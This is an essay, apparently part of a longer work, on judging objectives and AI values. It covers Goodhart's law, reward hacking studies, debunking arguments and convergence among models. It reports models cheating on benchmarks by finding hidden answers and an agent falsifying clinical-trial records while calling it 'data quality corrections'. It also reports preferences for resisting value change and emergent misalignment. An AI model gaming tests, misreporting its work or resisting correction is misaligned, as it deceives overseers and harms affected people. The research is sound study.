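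These results make it hard to say which choices express a model's real values. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script, and for none in the other three settings, which included news articles. Someone who had seen only the essays would think it cared a great deal about its own preservation. The model may have different values in different settings, or it may have one fairly stable aim, such as writing what it expects its audience to want, that leads it to choose differently for a teacher than for a newspaper's readers. Trhlik and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct. Their 1.2 million choices can't be used to tell, because both explanations predict that the choices will change with the setting.

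## What the pursuit of an objective shows about the objective

Inferring a machine's values from its behaviour is hard, but a designer who has written down an objective at least knows what she wrote. She may still have little idea what will happen when a capable machine pursues it. Even a machine whose objective is fixed can show that the objective is contradictory, unachievable, achievable only by unacceptable means, or not what the designer wanted. This is the best case for treating a fixed-objective agent as a source of evidence about its objective.

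### An objective that leaves something out

Suppose a head teacher has ten lessons a week to divide between reading and music. She values a timetable with $x$ reading lessons and $y$ music lessons at $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so each extra lesson in a subject adds less than the one before. She leaves the timetable to a program whose objective counts only $x$, because reading is easier to test than music.

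| Reading lessons | Music lessons | Program's score | Value to the head teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

If the school starts with two reading lessons, moving to five is an improvement by both measures. Beyond five, the program's score keeps rising while the head teacher loses more from music than she gains from reading. At eight she is back where she started, and the change from nine to ten costs her more than all the earlier changes put together. In terms of calculus, the effect of a little more reading on her value is

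$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{10-x}},$$

which is positive below five and negative above it.

If the teachers' union let the program move only three lessons, the program would stop at five, and the head teacher would think she had chosen an excellent objective. If the program could move every lesson, it would abolish music, and she would see that the same objective had been flawed all along.

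This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of school tests, which reveal less about pupils' ability the more teachers teach to the test.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a world with limited resources, a person who cares about several things, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine's changes ever settle down, everything the objective omits will end up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could trade away a little more of it for something the objective includes. One of their examples is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of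 the community. An objective that includes only revenue and engagement, or any other two of the four, makes things better for a while and then worse than at the start.

The head teacher's loss is limited because the number of music lessons can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be as large as you like if the neglected thing can fall far enough. They assume, roughly, that gains in one thing can't make up for losses in another forever.

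Goodhart's law can also apply when an objective covers everything that matters but measures it with some error. Suppose the head teacher picks whichever lesson plan produces the best exam results. A plan's score is its true merit out of 10, except that one plan in a thousand leaks the exam paper, and so scores 100 while teaching nothing. If she runs a small trial of 10 plans, the chance that any of them leaks the paper is $1-0.999^{10}$, or about 1%, so she will almost certainly pick a good plan and see no sign of the problem. If a program tries 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%, and it will almost certainly pick a worthless one.

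A capable agent that pursues a flawed measure doesn't always cause disaster. The outcome depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which makes huge ones extremely rare, the paper finds only a very weak form of the law. But if huge errors are sufficiently common compared with huge successes, a higher score tends to go with a worse result among the highest-scoring options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign case, in which further optimisation still helps, from a weak one, in which it becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does harm.

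### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

AI researchers call it reward misspecification when a reward function fails to capture what its designers want, and reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting that failure. In a famous early case, which OpenAI described in 2016, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

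Developers now often train language models with a reward model, a second network trained to score answers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but they did much worse on some kinds of bad answer. When expressions of uncertainty had been removed from the bad answer, one reward model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, so a system trained with it might well learn to sound more certain than it should.

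The most striking recent case involves a test of ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model can complete half the time. It isn't, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, how long the model can keep running. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what one does with such attempts:

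| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

METR regards none of these figures as robust. For instance, discarding the cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three estimates describe the same behaviour, and that behaviour doesn't determine which to use. METR normally counts cheating as failure because it wants to know whether a model can do the work. Someone who wanted to know how well the model could get past a test would have reason to count cheating as success.

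In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied how reward hacking changed from one model to the next. Using SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks, they compared each company's models on the tasks that all of them had passed. Language models acted as judges and confirmed a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the test. The share of tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for its GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for its Claude Fable 5. Many of the agents found the official solution in the project's stored history.

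As with the timetable, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have exposed a flaw that GPT-5.1 had mostly left hidden, though some of the increase may be due to differences in the models' access to project histories or the internet. But the rate fell in the next models from both companies, to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Part of Anthropic's drop arose because Fable 5.1 failed some tasks that Fable 5 had passed by cheating, but on the 36 tasks that both passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. So a more capable agent may leave a flaw unexploited, perhaps because its developers have trained it to. Someone who tested these tasks only on Astra would have had no reason to suspect a flaw.

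Reward hacking can also reflect a flaw in a different environment from the one where it is observed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested programming models on hard problems in an environment secured against leaks. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history, recovered deleted material or searched the computer for hidden tests. The paper interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak the answers. If so, their behaviour is evidence about their training objectives, not about the objective in the test.

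How often models cheat varies by model and by task. Luo and colleagues report that researchers in 2025 found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the model could see how the first set would be scored. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%, but warns against pooling figures from different studies. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found across 21 games that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another.

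### Objectives that nobody can achieve honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating more cleanly by giving models contradictory objectives. It alters the tests in programming tasks so that they conflict with the written instructions. The instructions might ask for a program that rounds prices down, while the test accepts only prices rounded up. A model that passes must have broken the instructions, for example by changing the test.

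An agent's failure is weak evidence that its objective contradicts itself, because the agent may not be capable enough. If a very capable agent can succeed only by tampering with the test, that is stronger evidence. Even then, someone would have to compare the test with the instructions to find the contradiction. Zhong and colleagues could do this from the start because they had put the contradiction there.

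*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which an agent is under pressure to reach a target but must also follow legal, ethical or safety rules. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database have a test result low enough to qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 suggested, without evidence, that the other 25 results might be data entry errors. It replaced them with invented ones and reported that it had applied "data quality corrections".

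Across the scenarios, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for most of the 12 models. Grok broke the rules in 56% of runs even when its instructions described the target without insisting on it.

An agent's pursuit of an objective is informative only if someone can see how the agent got its results. In the clinical trial, an agent that invited the 30 eligible patients and then stopped would have shown its manager that the quota could not be met honestly. MiniMax's model falsified the records instead, so the quota would have looked attainable to a manager who saw only the number of invitations.

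### Where the verdict comes from

In each of these cases, the reasoning against the objective goes roughly like this:

1. Pursuing the objective as far as possible leads to a certain result.
2. That result is unacceptable.
3. If pursuing an objective as far as possible leads to an unacceptable result, nobody should pursue it that far.

The agent's behaviour is evidence only for step 1. A head teacher who cared only about reading would consider the timetable with ten reading lessons a complete success. Similarly, the recruiting agent's behaviour shows that it reached the quota by falsifying medical records, but a manager who objects to this must already think that falsifying them is wrong.

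Logic alone is enough to prove that nobody can achieve a contradictory objective, but it can't be used to decide whether the programmer should correct the instructions or the test. An unattainable objective also isn't always a bad one. A surgeon who aims never to lose a patient will fail, but she may have good reason to keep trying.

An objective isn't always at fault when it differs from what its author wanted. Suppose a blackmailer writes a program to maximise the number of replies he gets, and it ends up writing friendly letters without threats because those get the most replies. The program's behaviour shows that his objective differs from his intention, but the objective is the better of the two. We need a view about whether blackmail is wrong to decide which one is at fault.

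Step 1 doesn't require an agent. The hiker who found a machine adding limestone to a lake could not learn from its skill whether its objective was worthwhile, because it would have pursued a worthless objective just as skilfully. If she saw that trout had returned to the lake and thought this was good, she would have a reason to approve of the objective. But she would have learned as much if a landslide had tipped the same limestone into the water. Likewise, anyone could have counted the eligible patients in the database. Capable agents are still useful because they find results that nobody thought to look for.

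Li and colleagues also found that models often judged their own conduct unethical when they assessed it afterwards. If a model's disapproval of the falsified records is evidence of what is right, it is evidence because it is a judgement, as the ecologist's choice of objective was for the hiker. The model's pursuit of the quota, if it counted as evidence, would instead support falsifying the records.

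### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a method, reflective equilibrium, that explains how a judgement about consequences can count against a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. We start with our considered judgements, the ones we make when we are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. We then look for principles that fit and explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, we change one or the other, and we continue until the principles and judgements agree.

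In narrow reflective equilibrium, we mostly make our initial opinions consistent with one another. In the wide form, which Rawls preferred, we also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant scientific findings, and we may give up some of our initial judgements. An agent's behaviour can contribute to the wide form by providing more facts about what a principle leads to.

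Suppose the head teacher accepted the principle that more reading is always better. When the program abolishes music, she judges that this is bad for the children, so she can't keep both the principle and the judgement. She might decide that reading matters only up to a point. But if she found out that half the children couldn't read, she might keep the principle and accept a year without music. Brun (2017) explains in *Thought Experiments in Ethics* that a case like this can show that we need to revise something without showing what we should revise.

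The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still be fiction. The paperclip maximiser shows the strength of this objection. If it made judgements, it would presumably hold that more paperclips are always better and that its planet of factories is splendid, so its principle and its judgement would already agree. It could study every argument against paperclips without being persuaded by any of them.

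Defenders of the method can reply that nobody has to accept a conclusion just because someone reached it by careful reflection. T. M. Scanlon recommended finding where the other person's reasoning diverged from ours and asking who made the better decision there. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares someone with an unshakeable belief in killing at random to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who may follow all the correct procedures and still reach unreasonable conclusions. This reply seems fair, but it concedes that the method is only as good as the judgements people bring to it or come to accept along the way, so examining the consequences of a view won't correct someone who would welcome all of them.

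### Objectives that defeat themselves

An objective can be worthwhile even if trying to achieve it is self-defeating. Someone who tries very hard to fall asleep often stays awake, for example, but sleep is still worth having, and the sensible conclusion is to stop trying so hard. So although it would be useful to be able to criticise an objective without relying on the observer's values, showing that it fails by its own standard may not be enough.

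In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked what this kind of failure shows about a theory. His main example was the self-interest theory, which gives each person the aim of making his own life go as well as possible. In one case, your car breaks down in the desert at night, and you promise the only passing driver a large reward if he takes you home. You are a hopeless liar, and you never do anything that you expect to be worse for you. Once you are home, paying him would be worse for you, so you would break your promise. He can see this in your face and drives off. Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating when people achieve its aims less well because they try to achieve them. But he denied that the self-interest theory fails on its own terms here, because under the theory you should become trustworthy if you can.

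A theory is directly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well by *successfully* following it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the self-interest theory is self-defeating in this way. If two collectors swap stamps only once, both follow the theory by cheating, and both end up worse off than if they had been honest. Parfit thought the theory still didn't fail on its own terms, because it prescribes what is best for each person individually, and each collector did that. It would fail on its own terms only if it were meant as a code for the two of them together.

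Parfit argued that a theory can defeat its own aims and still be true. He imagined that Satan knows which moral theory is best and makes everyone who believes it do badly by its standards. If the theory forbids all deception, its believers become more deceitful. We would be better off not believing the theory, but Satan's interference would not show that it was false.

Parfit admitted that this depends on what morality is. If people construct morality together, a moral theory may have to be one that everyone could publicly accept, which would rule out a theory that told everyone to believe a different one. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) also disputes his view that a moral theory that is only indirectly self-defeating need not be flawed.

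Parfit also remarked that "Many bad theories do not condemn themselves." The aim of maximising paperclips is an example. A machine that pursues it gets more paperclips, and two machines that share it get more still, so an observer who looked only for self-defeating objectives would find nothing wrong with it.

### Whether extreme cases mislead us

Many of the cases philosophers use to test principles are very strange, and some critics doubt that our intuitions about them are worth much. Peter Singer argued that people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but not to diverting the trolley so that it kills someone else, because our ancestors evolved strong feelings about violence at close quarters and had no experience of switching tracks. Judgements about such cases also seem to depend on things that shouldn't matter. In a 2015 experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel and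 Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of the cases influenced even professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

This objection doesn't apply to most of the examples of reward hacking, because stealing the answers to a test and inventing a patient's results are not exotic. It is also hard to see why an imaginary case should be unreliable just because it is unrealistic. Brun points out that some questions about unrealistic cases are easy. If a person could split into two people, and each of these split again, and then again, we could easily count the results. Brun thinks a strange case is more likely to mislead us if its strangeness takes away something we need to judge it.

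R. M. Hare thought that principles meant to guide everyday life only need to give the right answers in the world as it is. "More reading is better" may serve a teacher well, since she would stop adding reading lessons long before she had cut every music lesson. But a program with this principle as its objective won't stop where she would. Its designer therefore has to consider what the principle implies at ten reading lessons, even if no sensible school has ever tried that many.

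We can judge the paperclip maximiser's work without any experience of paperclip factories on other planets, because what matters most is that everyone is dead. The objection that we lack the relevant experience has more force against our reaction to Häggström's imagined machine, which turns all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. We understand what would be lost, but we have almost no idea what it would be like to be the things that replaced us, or whether they would be conscious at all. Our horror at this future is some evidence against the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. Our reaction to the falsified medical records is stronger evidence against meeting a quota at any cost.

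## Whether agreement among AI systems would be evidence about values

The limestone machine's skill gave the hiker no evidence about whether its objective was justified. She might get more help from AI systems that don't have this objective and can discuss the reasons for and against it. Suppose she asks five of them whether the objective is justified, and all five say it is. The answer depends partly on water chemistry and partly on how much it matters whether trout live in the lake.

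In other subjects, agreement like this can be excellent evidence. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. They relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water and the blue of the sky, yet they gave roughly the same number. This would have been an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules, and most of the remaining sceptics came to accept that molecules exist. Similarly, if capable AI systems with little in common all concluded that an objective was justified, a natural explanation would be that there are good reasons for it and that each system recognised them.

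### Five witnesses

Suppose each system says yes with probability 2/3 if the objective is justified and 1/3 if it isn't, so that a single yes has a likelihood ratio of 2. The answers are independent if, once we fix whether the objective is justified, one system's answer tells us nothing about another's. The ratios then multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{five yeses} \mid J)}{P(\text{five yeses} \mid \neg J)} = \frac{(2/3)^5}{(1/3)^5} = 2^5 = 32$$

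The hiker started with odds of 1:4, so her odds should now be 8:1, a probability of 89%. But if all five systems are repeating the same article, they count as one source. The ratio is then only 2, and her odds rise to 1:2, or 33%.

She may not know whether they share a source. If $s$ is the chance that they do, the ratio for five yeses is

$$\frac{s(2/3) + (1-s)(2/3)^5}{s(1/3) + (1-s)(1/3)^5}.$$

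| Chance that all five repeat one source | Likelihood ratio | Hiker's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 89% |
| 10% | 5 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 37% |
| 100% | 2 | 33% |

Even a small chance that AI systems share a source of error removes most of the evidence their agreement provides. If five independent systems each had a one-in-three chance of wrongly answering yes, all five would do so only once in 243 times. So if all five do wrongly answer yes, their error probably has a common source.

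Current language models are much closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. Their developers train them on much of the same text, then use similar feedback to make their answers helpful and inoffensive. Some models also learn from other models' answers. Greater capability doesn't make a model more independent, since it may only help the model reproduce what people usually write.

The hiker also mustn't count the same evidence twice. If she already knows that most people who write about lakes want trout in them, and the five models have merely learned this opinion from such people, the models' agreement gives her no new evidence.

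### Agreement in belief and agreement in motivation

Agents can agree about what is right without wanting the same things. A paperclip maximiser might accept that killing is wrong and have no inclination to stop killing. It is also possible for agents to want the same thing but disagree about what should happen. Kant repeats a remark attributed to Francis I of France, that he wanted what his rival Charles V wanted. Both wanted Milan, so they fought over it.

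The witness calculation applies to beliefs, because it treats each answer as a judgement about whether the objective is justified. A shared desire can be evidence in the same way only if the agents came to want the thing by judging it worth wanting. If one machine wants paperclips and another wants staples, both may support a rule against theft because each has steel to protect. Their agreement on that rule is not evidence about whether either product is worth making.

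Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that language models understand morality far better than they behave. So if five models all answer that lying is wrong, we can't assume they would avoid lying. Models that all avoid lying may also have learned the habit without ever judging it to be right.

### Whether more capable models come to want the same things

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair to them in both orders. They then fitted a utility with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome. To predict how often a model would choose $x$ over $y$, they divided the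 gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted frequency is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if $x$ averages 1, $y$ averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. More capable models made choices that fitted a set of utilities better, and the largest models had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1% of the time. More capable models also had more similar utilities, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two models' utilities are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

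If capable AI systems were discovering the same reasons, we would expect their preferences to converge, but there are other explanations for convergence. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models they studied converge because their training texts overlap, though they didn't test this. Developers usually make models more capable partly by training them on more text, so the training texts of two capable models may overlap more than those of two weak ones.

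The models may also look more alike simply because they answer more consistently. If each model's utilities average zero, cosine similarity is the same as correlation, and random errors reduce a correlation in a predictable way:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of the variation in each model's measured utilities that aren't due to random error. Suppose the true correlation between two models' utilities is 0.8. If half the variation in each is error, we will measure a correlation of 0.4. If the error falls to a tenth, we will measure 0.72, and the models will seem to have converged although their underlying preferences are no more alike than before.

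Mazeika and colleagues did not treat the models' preferences as discoveries about which values are justified either. They calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They considered such preferences faults and experimented with replacing a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. More reassuringly, larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

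It isn't clear that GPT-4o had the preference about nationalities. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o compared lives from the same countries on two scales. When a four-point scale forced it to favour one country, its answers ranked the countries in a hierarchy, but when a five-point scale included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

The rankings may not reveal what motivates a model either, since the models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly. They were capable of better work, because blind judges preferred what they produced 76.8% of the time when the researchers stressed the importance of performing well. The outcome could also affect the quality of their work, since they did worse for plainly harmful causes, but their own rankings of ordinary outcomes made no difference.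 The convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore be mostly in how models answer forced choices.

They also found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. If the models would act on this aversion, greater capability might make them less willing to revise their values. Agreement among systems that never reconsider their values is evidence of how they started rather than of the reasons they have considered.

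### What happens when models discuss a moral question

Discussion seems a better way to find out whether models respond to reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took the 1,000 everyday disputes on which human commenters disagreed most from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models picked one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was, and had up to four rounds to agree.

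In one version, both models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately in 66% of the disputes. But GPT-4.1 cleared the writer in about 79% of cases and Claude in about 56%, so both would have cleared the writer about 44% of the time even if their answers had been unrelated. When they disagreed, Claude was usually the one to change its verdict. It did so in 28% of all the disputes, compared with only 3% for GPT-4.1. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in just six disputes out of 1,000.

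In the other version, the models took turns, so the second saw the first's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 became very likely to agree with a verdict it had seen. When Claude went first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 went first. Across the debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each model that had already given a verdict in a round multiplied by about 9 the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same one. The figure was about 5 for Gemini and close to 1 for Claude.

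The merits of a dispute don't depend on which model answers first, so if GPT-4.1 gives a verdict largely because Claude has just given it, its answer adds little evidence to Claude's. When all three models took turns, they reached agreement in nearly every dispute, but that agreement is weaker evidence than the partial agreement among models that had answered separately.

Some of the agreement may still have come from persuasion. When models ended up with the same verdict, their explanations also became more alike, and typically appealed to about three of the same five values. But a model that copies a verdict may copy the reasons for it too. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to give agreement as much weight as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but reached agreement no more often.

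The only comparison of model sizes involved two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smaller model failed to agree with its opponents in 28 to 31% of disputes, compared with 8 to 15% for the larger. It also changed its verdict more than any other model, often without reaching agreement, so it may just have been worse at following a discussion. All these models are old, and the researchers ran each debate only once.

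### Who should get the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' choices with those of people in earlier studies. Each model separately decided which of two patients should receive a single kidney, given facts such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models often disagreed with the majority of people.

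The models also disagreed with one another. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' drinking habits or health, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. GPT-4o favoured a patient with more dependants if everything else was equal, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured one with fewer. So these models aren't simply repeating one another. But they mostly agree where people already agree, which is where people least need their help.

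Capability doesn't obviously explain the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 received extra training in reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 did not, yet both gave age the same rigid priority. This points more to shared origins than to independent discovery that age matters most.

Each model's answers were much more uniform than the human participants'. Across 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the individual models. The models rarely chose to toss a coin, though people often did. Getting the same answer from one model sixty times therefore doesn't provide sixty independent pieces of evidence.

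Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. Training raised one model's accuracy in predicting people's choices, that of Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%. Like the other three, it also began to toss coins, though mostly in cases where people had not. A few thousand examples changed what these models chose, without any new argument about who deserves a kidney.

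### Narrow training and broad changes

Training can also change values unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

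Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent it by varying the schedule of one such course of training. They found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The effect was uneven, and they could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the training from its internal activity when it read them beforehand. They also found that the training changed this activity in similar ways for the narrow task and the unrelated questions.

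Training on insecure code led GPT-4o to favour enslaving people without making it wiser or giving it a good argument for that view. If researchers trained five models on the same code and all five became hostile to humans, their agreement would be evidence about the code. GPT-4o's earlier, kinder answers could still have been worth something, just as a doctor's judgement could have been good before a head injury ruined it. But the experiment shows that something other than reasons can change a model's apparent values very broadly, so we need to know how a model came to hold a value before we treat its opinion as evidence.

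### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining its origin. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. You no longer have any reason to hold the belief, because the pill would have worked just as well if there were no baobabs there. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia.

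Sharon Street, who defended the man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, made the best-known argument of this kind about values in 2006. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced which values people hold.
2. It favoured values that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were true.
3. So if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them.

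A realist might reply that our ancestors survived *because* they recognised moral truths. Street thought there was a simpler explanation. Parents who think they ought to look after their children have more surviving children, whether or not they really ought to. Charles Darwin had remarked that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street concluded that things do matter, but that what matters depends on what we value, so there is no coincidence to explain.

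We can make a similar argument about AI systems. Training strongly influences the values a model expresses, and it favours answers that resemble human writing or please raters, whether or not the values in those answers are justified. It would therefore be a coincidence if the model's values were justified. If this is right, the hiker should treat the model's approval of the limestone like the effect of a pill, and keep her odds at 1:4. Approval from several models would not change those odds, because the same kind of training influenced them all.

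The reply to both arguments is that a belief's origin undermines it only if the process that produced the belief isn't sensitive to the reasons for it. A botany teacher also causes her students' beliefs, but she wouldn't teach them that baobabs grow in Australia if botanists hadn't found any there. Human writing contains arguments about ethics as well as prejudices, and the people who rate a model's answers may prefer those that take everyone's interests into account. To the extent that they do so for good reasons, training passes on some sensitivity to those reasons. A model might also learn to recognise good arguments in general and apply this skill to arguments its trainers never considered.

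We can check what the botany teacher taught by going to Australia. To check whether the raters' preferences tracked good reasons, we have to rely on our own moral judgement, which Street's argument calls into question. We also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight, but eyesight lets us make predictions that could fail, such as that we will bump into a table. It is harder to say what predictions could test our moral judgement in the same way. The reply therefore shows that training could produce reliable moral judgement, but we need other evidence that it has.

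Dale and Saad are mainly interested in what would happen if advanced AI systems took debunking arguments seriously. A system would know that humans chose its values, and that humans are products of evolution who often influence others for bad reasons. It might come to distrust those values, as a child raised in a strict religion might later distrust hers. It could also take such arguments too far, moving from the claim that our neglect of animals is mere tribalism to the conclusion that caring especially about one's friends and family is tribalism too. It might even seek out debunking arguments against whichever values it found inconvenient.

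If several AI systems rejected the same value after reading the same debunking argument, their agreement would still come from one source. It would provide about as much evidence against the value as the argument itself, which people could read and assess.

### A better test

Researchers could design a test in which agreement would be stronger evidence. Suppose they want to test whether reflection leads AI systems to the view that people's suffering matters equally wherever they were born. They would start by stating publicly how much agreement they expect and what result would count against their hypothesis. Otherwise, with hundreds of values to choose from, they could always find one the systems happened to agree on.

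The systems would need to learn from different material, and some might never see texts that argue for the conclusion. Excluding such texts is difficult. Dale and Saad, discussing whether designers could hide debunking arguments from a system, note that the important ideas recur in many forms throughout a large collection of text. One could instead train a system only on books written before 1700, when few authors called for the abolition of slavery, and see whether it reached that conclusion. This would test the method on a question whose answer we are confident of, but there may be too little text from the period to make such a system very capable.

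The systems should also start with different values. Researchers could train one to favour its compatriots, another to favour its family and a third to care mainly about honour. They would have to leave each system able to revise these values and avoid rewarding it for reaching the expected answer. They should also vary capability while keeping the training material as similar as possible. This would help to separate the effects of capability and training material, which probably increased together in the models Mazeika and colleagues tested.

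Each system would answer privately before any discussion, with "no preference" as an option. The researchers would then vary who spoke first. They could include some arbitrary questions, such as whether odd numbers are nicer than even ones. If the systems converged just as much on these, they would probably be conforming to one another. The possible explanations would then predict different results:

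| Explanation of agreement | Systems trained on different material | Discussion in a different order | Arbitrary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training text | Agreement mostly disappears | Little change | Agreement where the texts agree |
| Conformity | Agreement only after discussion | The favoured answer may change | Agreement after discussion |
| Response to the same reasons | Agreement remains | Little change | No special agreement |

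Assessing only the systems' verdicts would not be enough. Snoswell and colleagues examined 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that all but one assessed verdicts, while only 33 asked for justifications. Nearly all the papers used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may already have seen in training. Only one left the model to pick out the morally relevant facts from a stream of raw information.

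To assess the arguments, researchers could show them to judges with differing moral views and hide the conclusions where possible. They could also check whether a system relies on the reasons it gives. If it supports adding limestone to a lake because the trout will otherwise die, it should reconsider on learning that the lake has never had trout. If it keeps its verdict and invents another reason, the first reason probably didn't lead to the verdict. Researchers could also test whether a system acts on its new view even when this makes its other aims harder to achieve, since its beliefs may have changed without its motivation changing.

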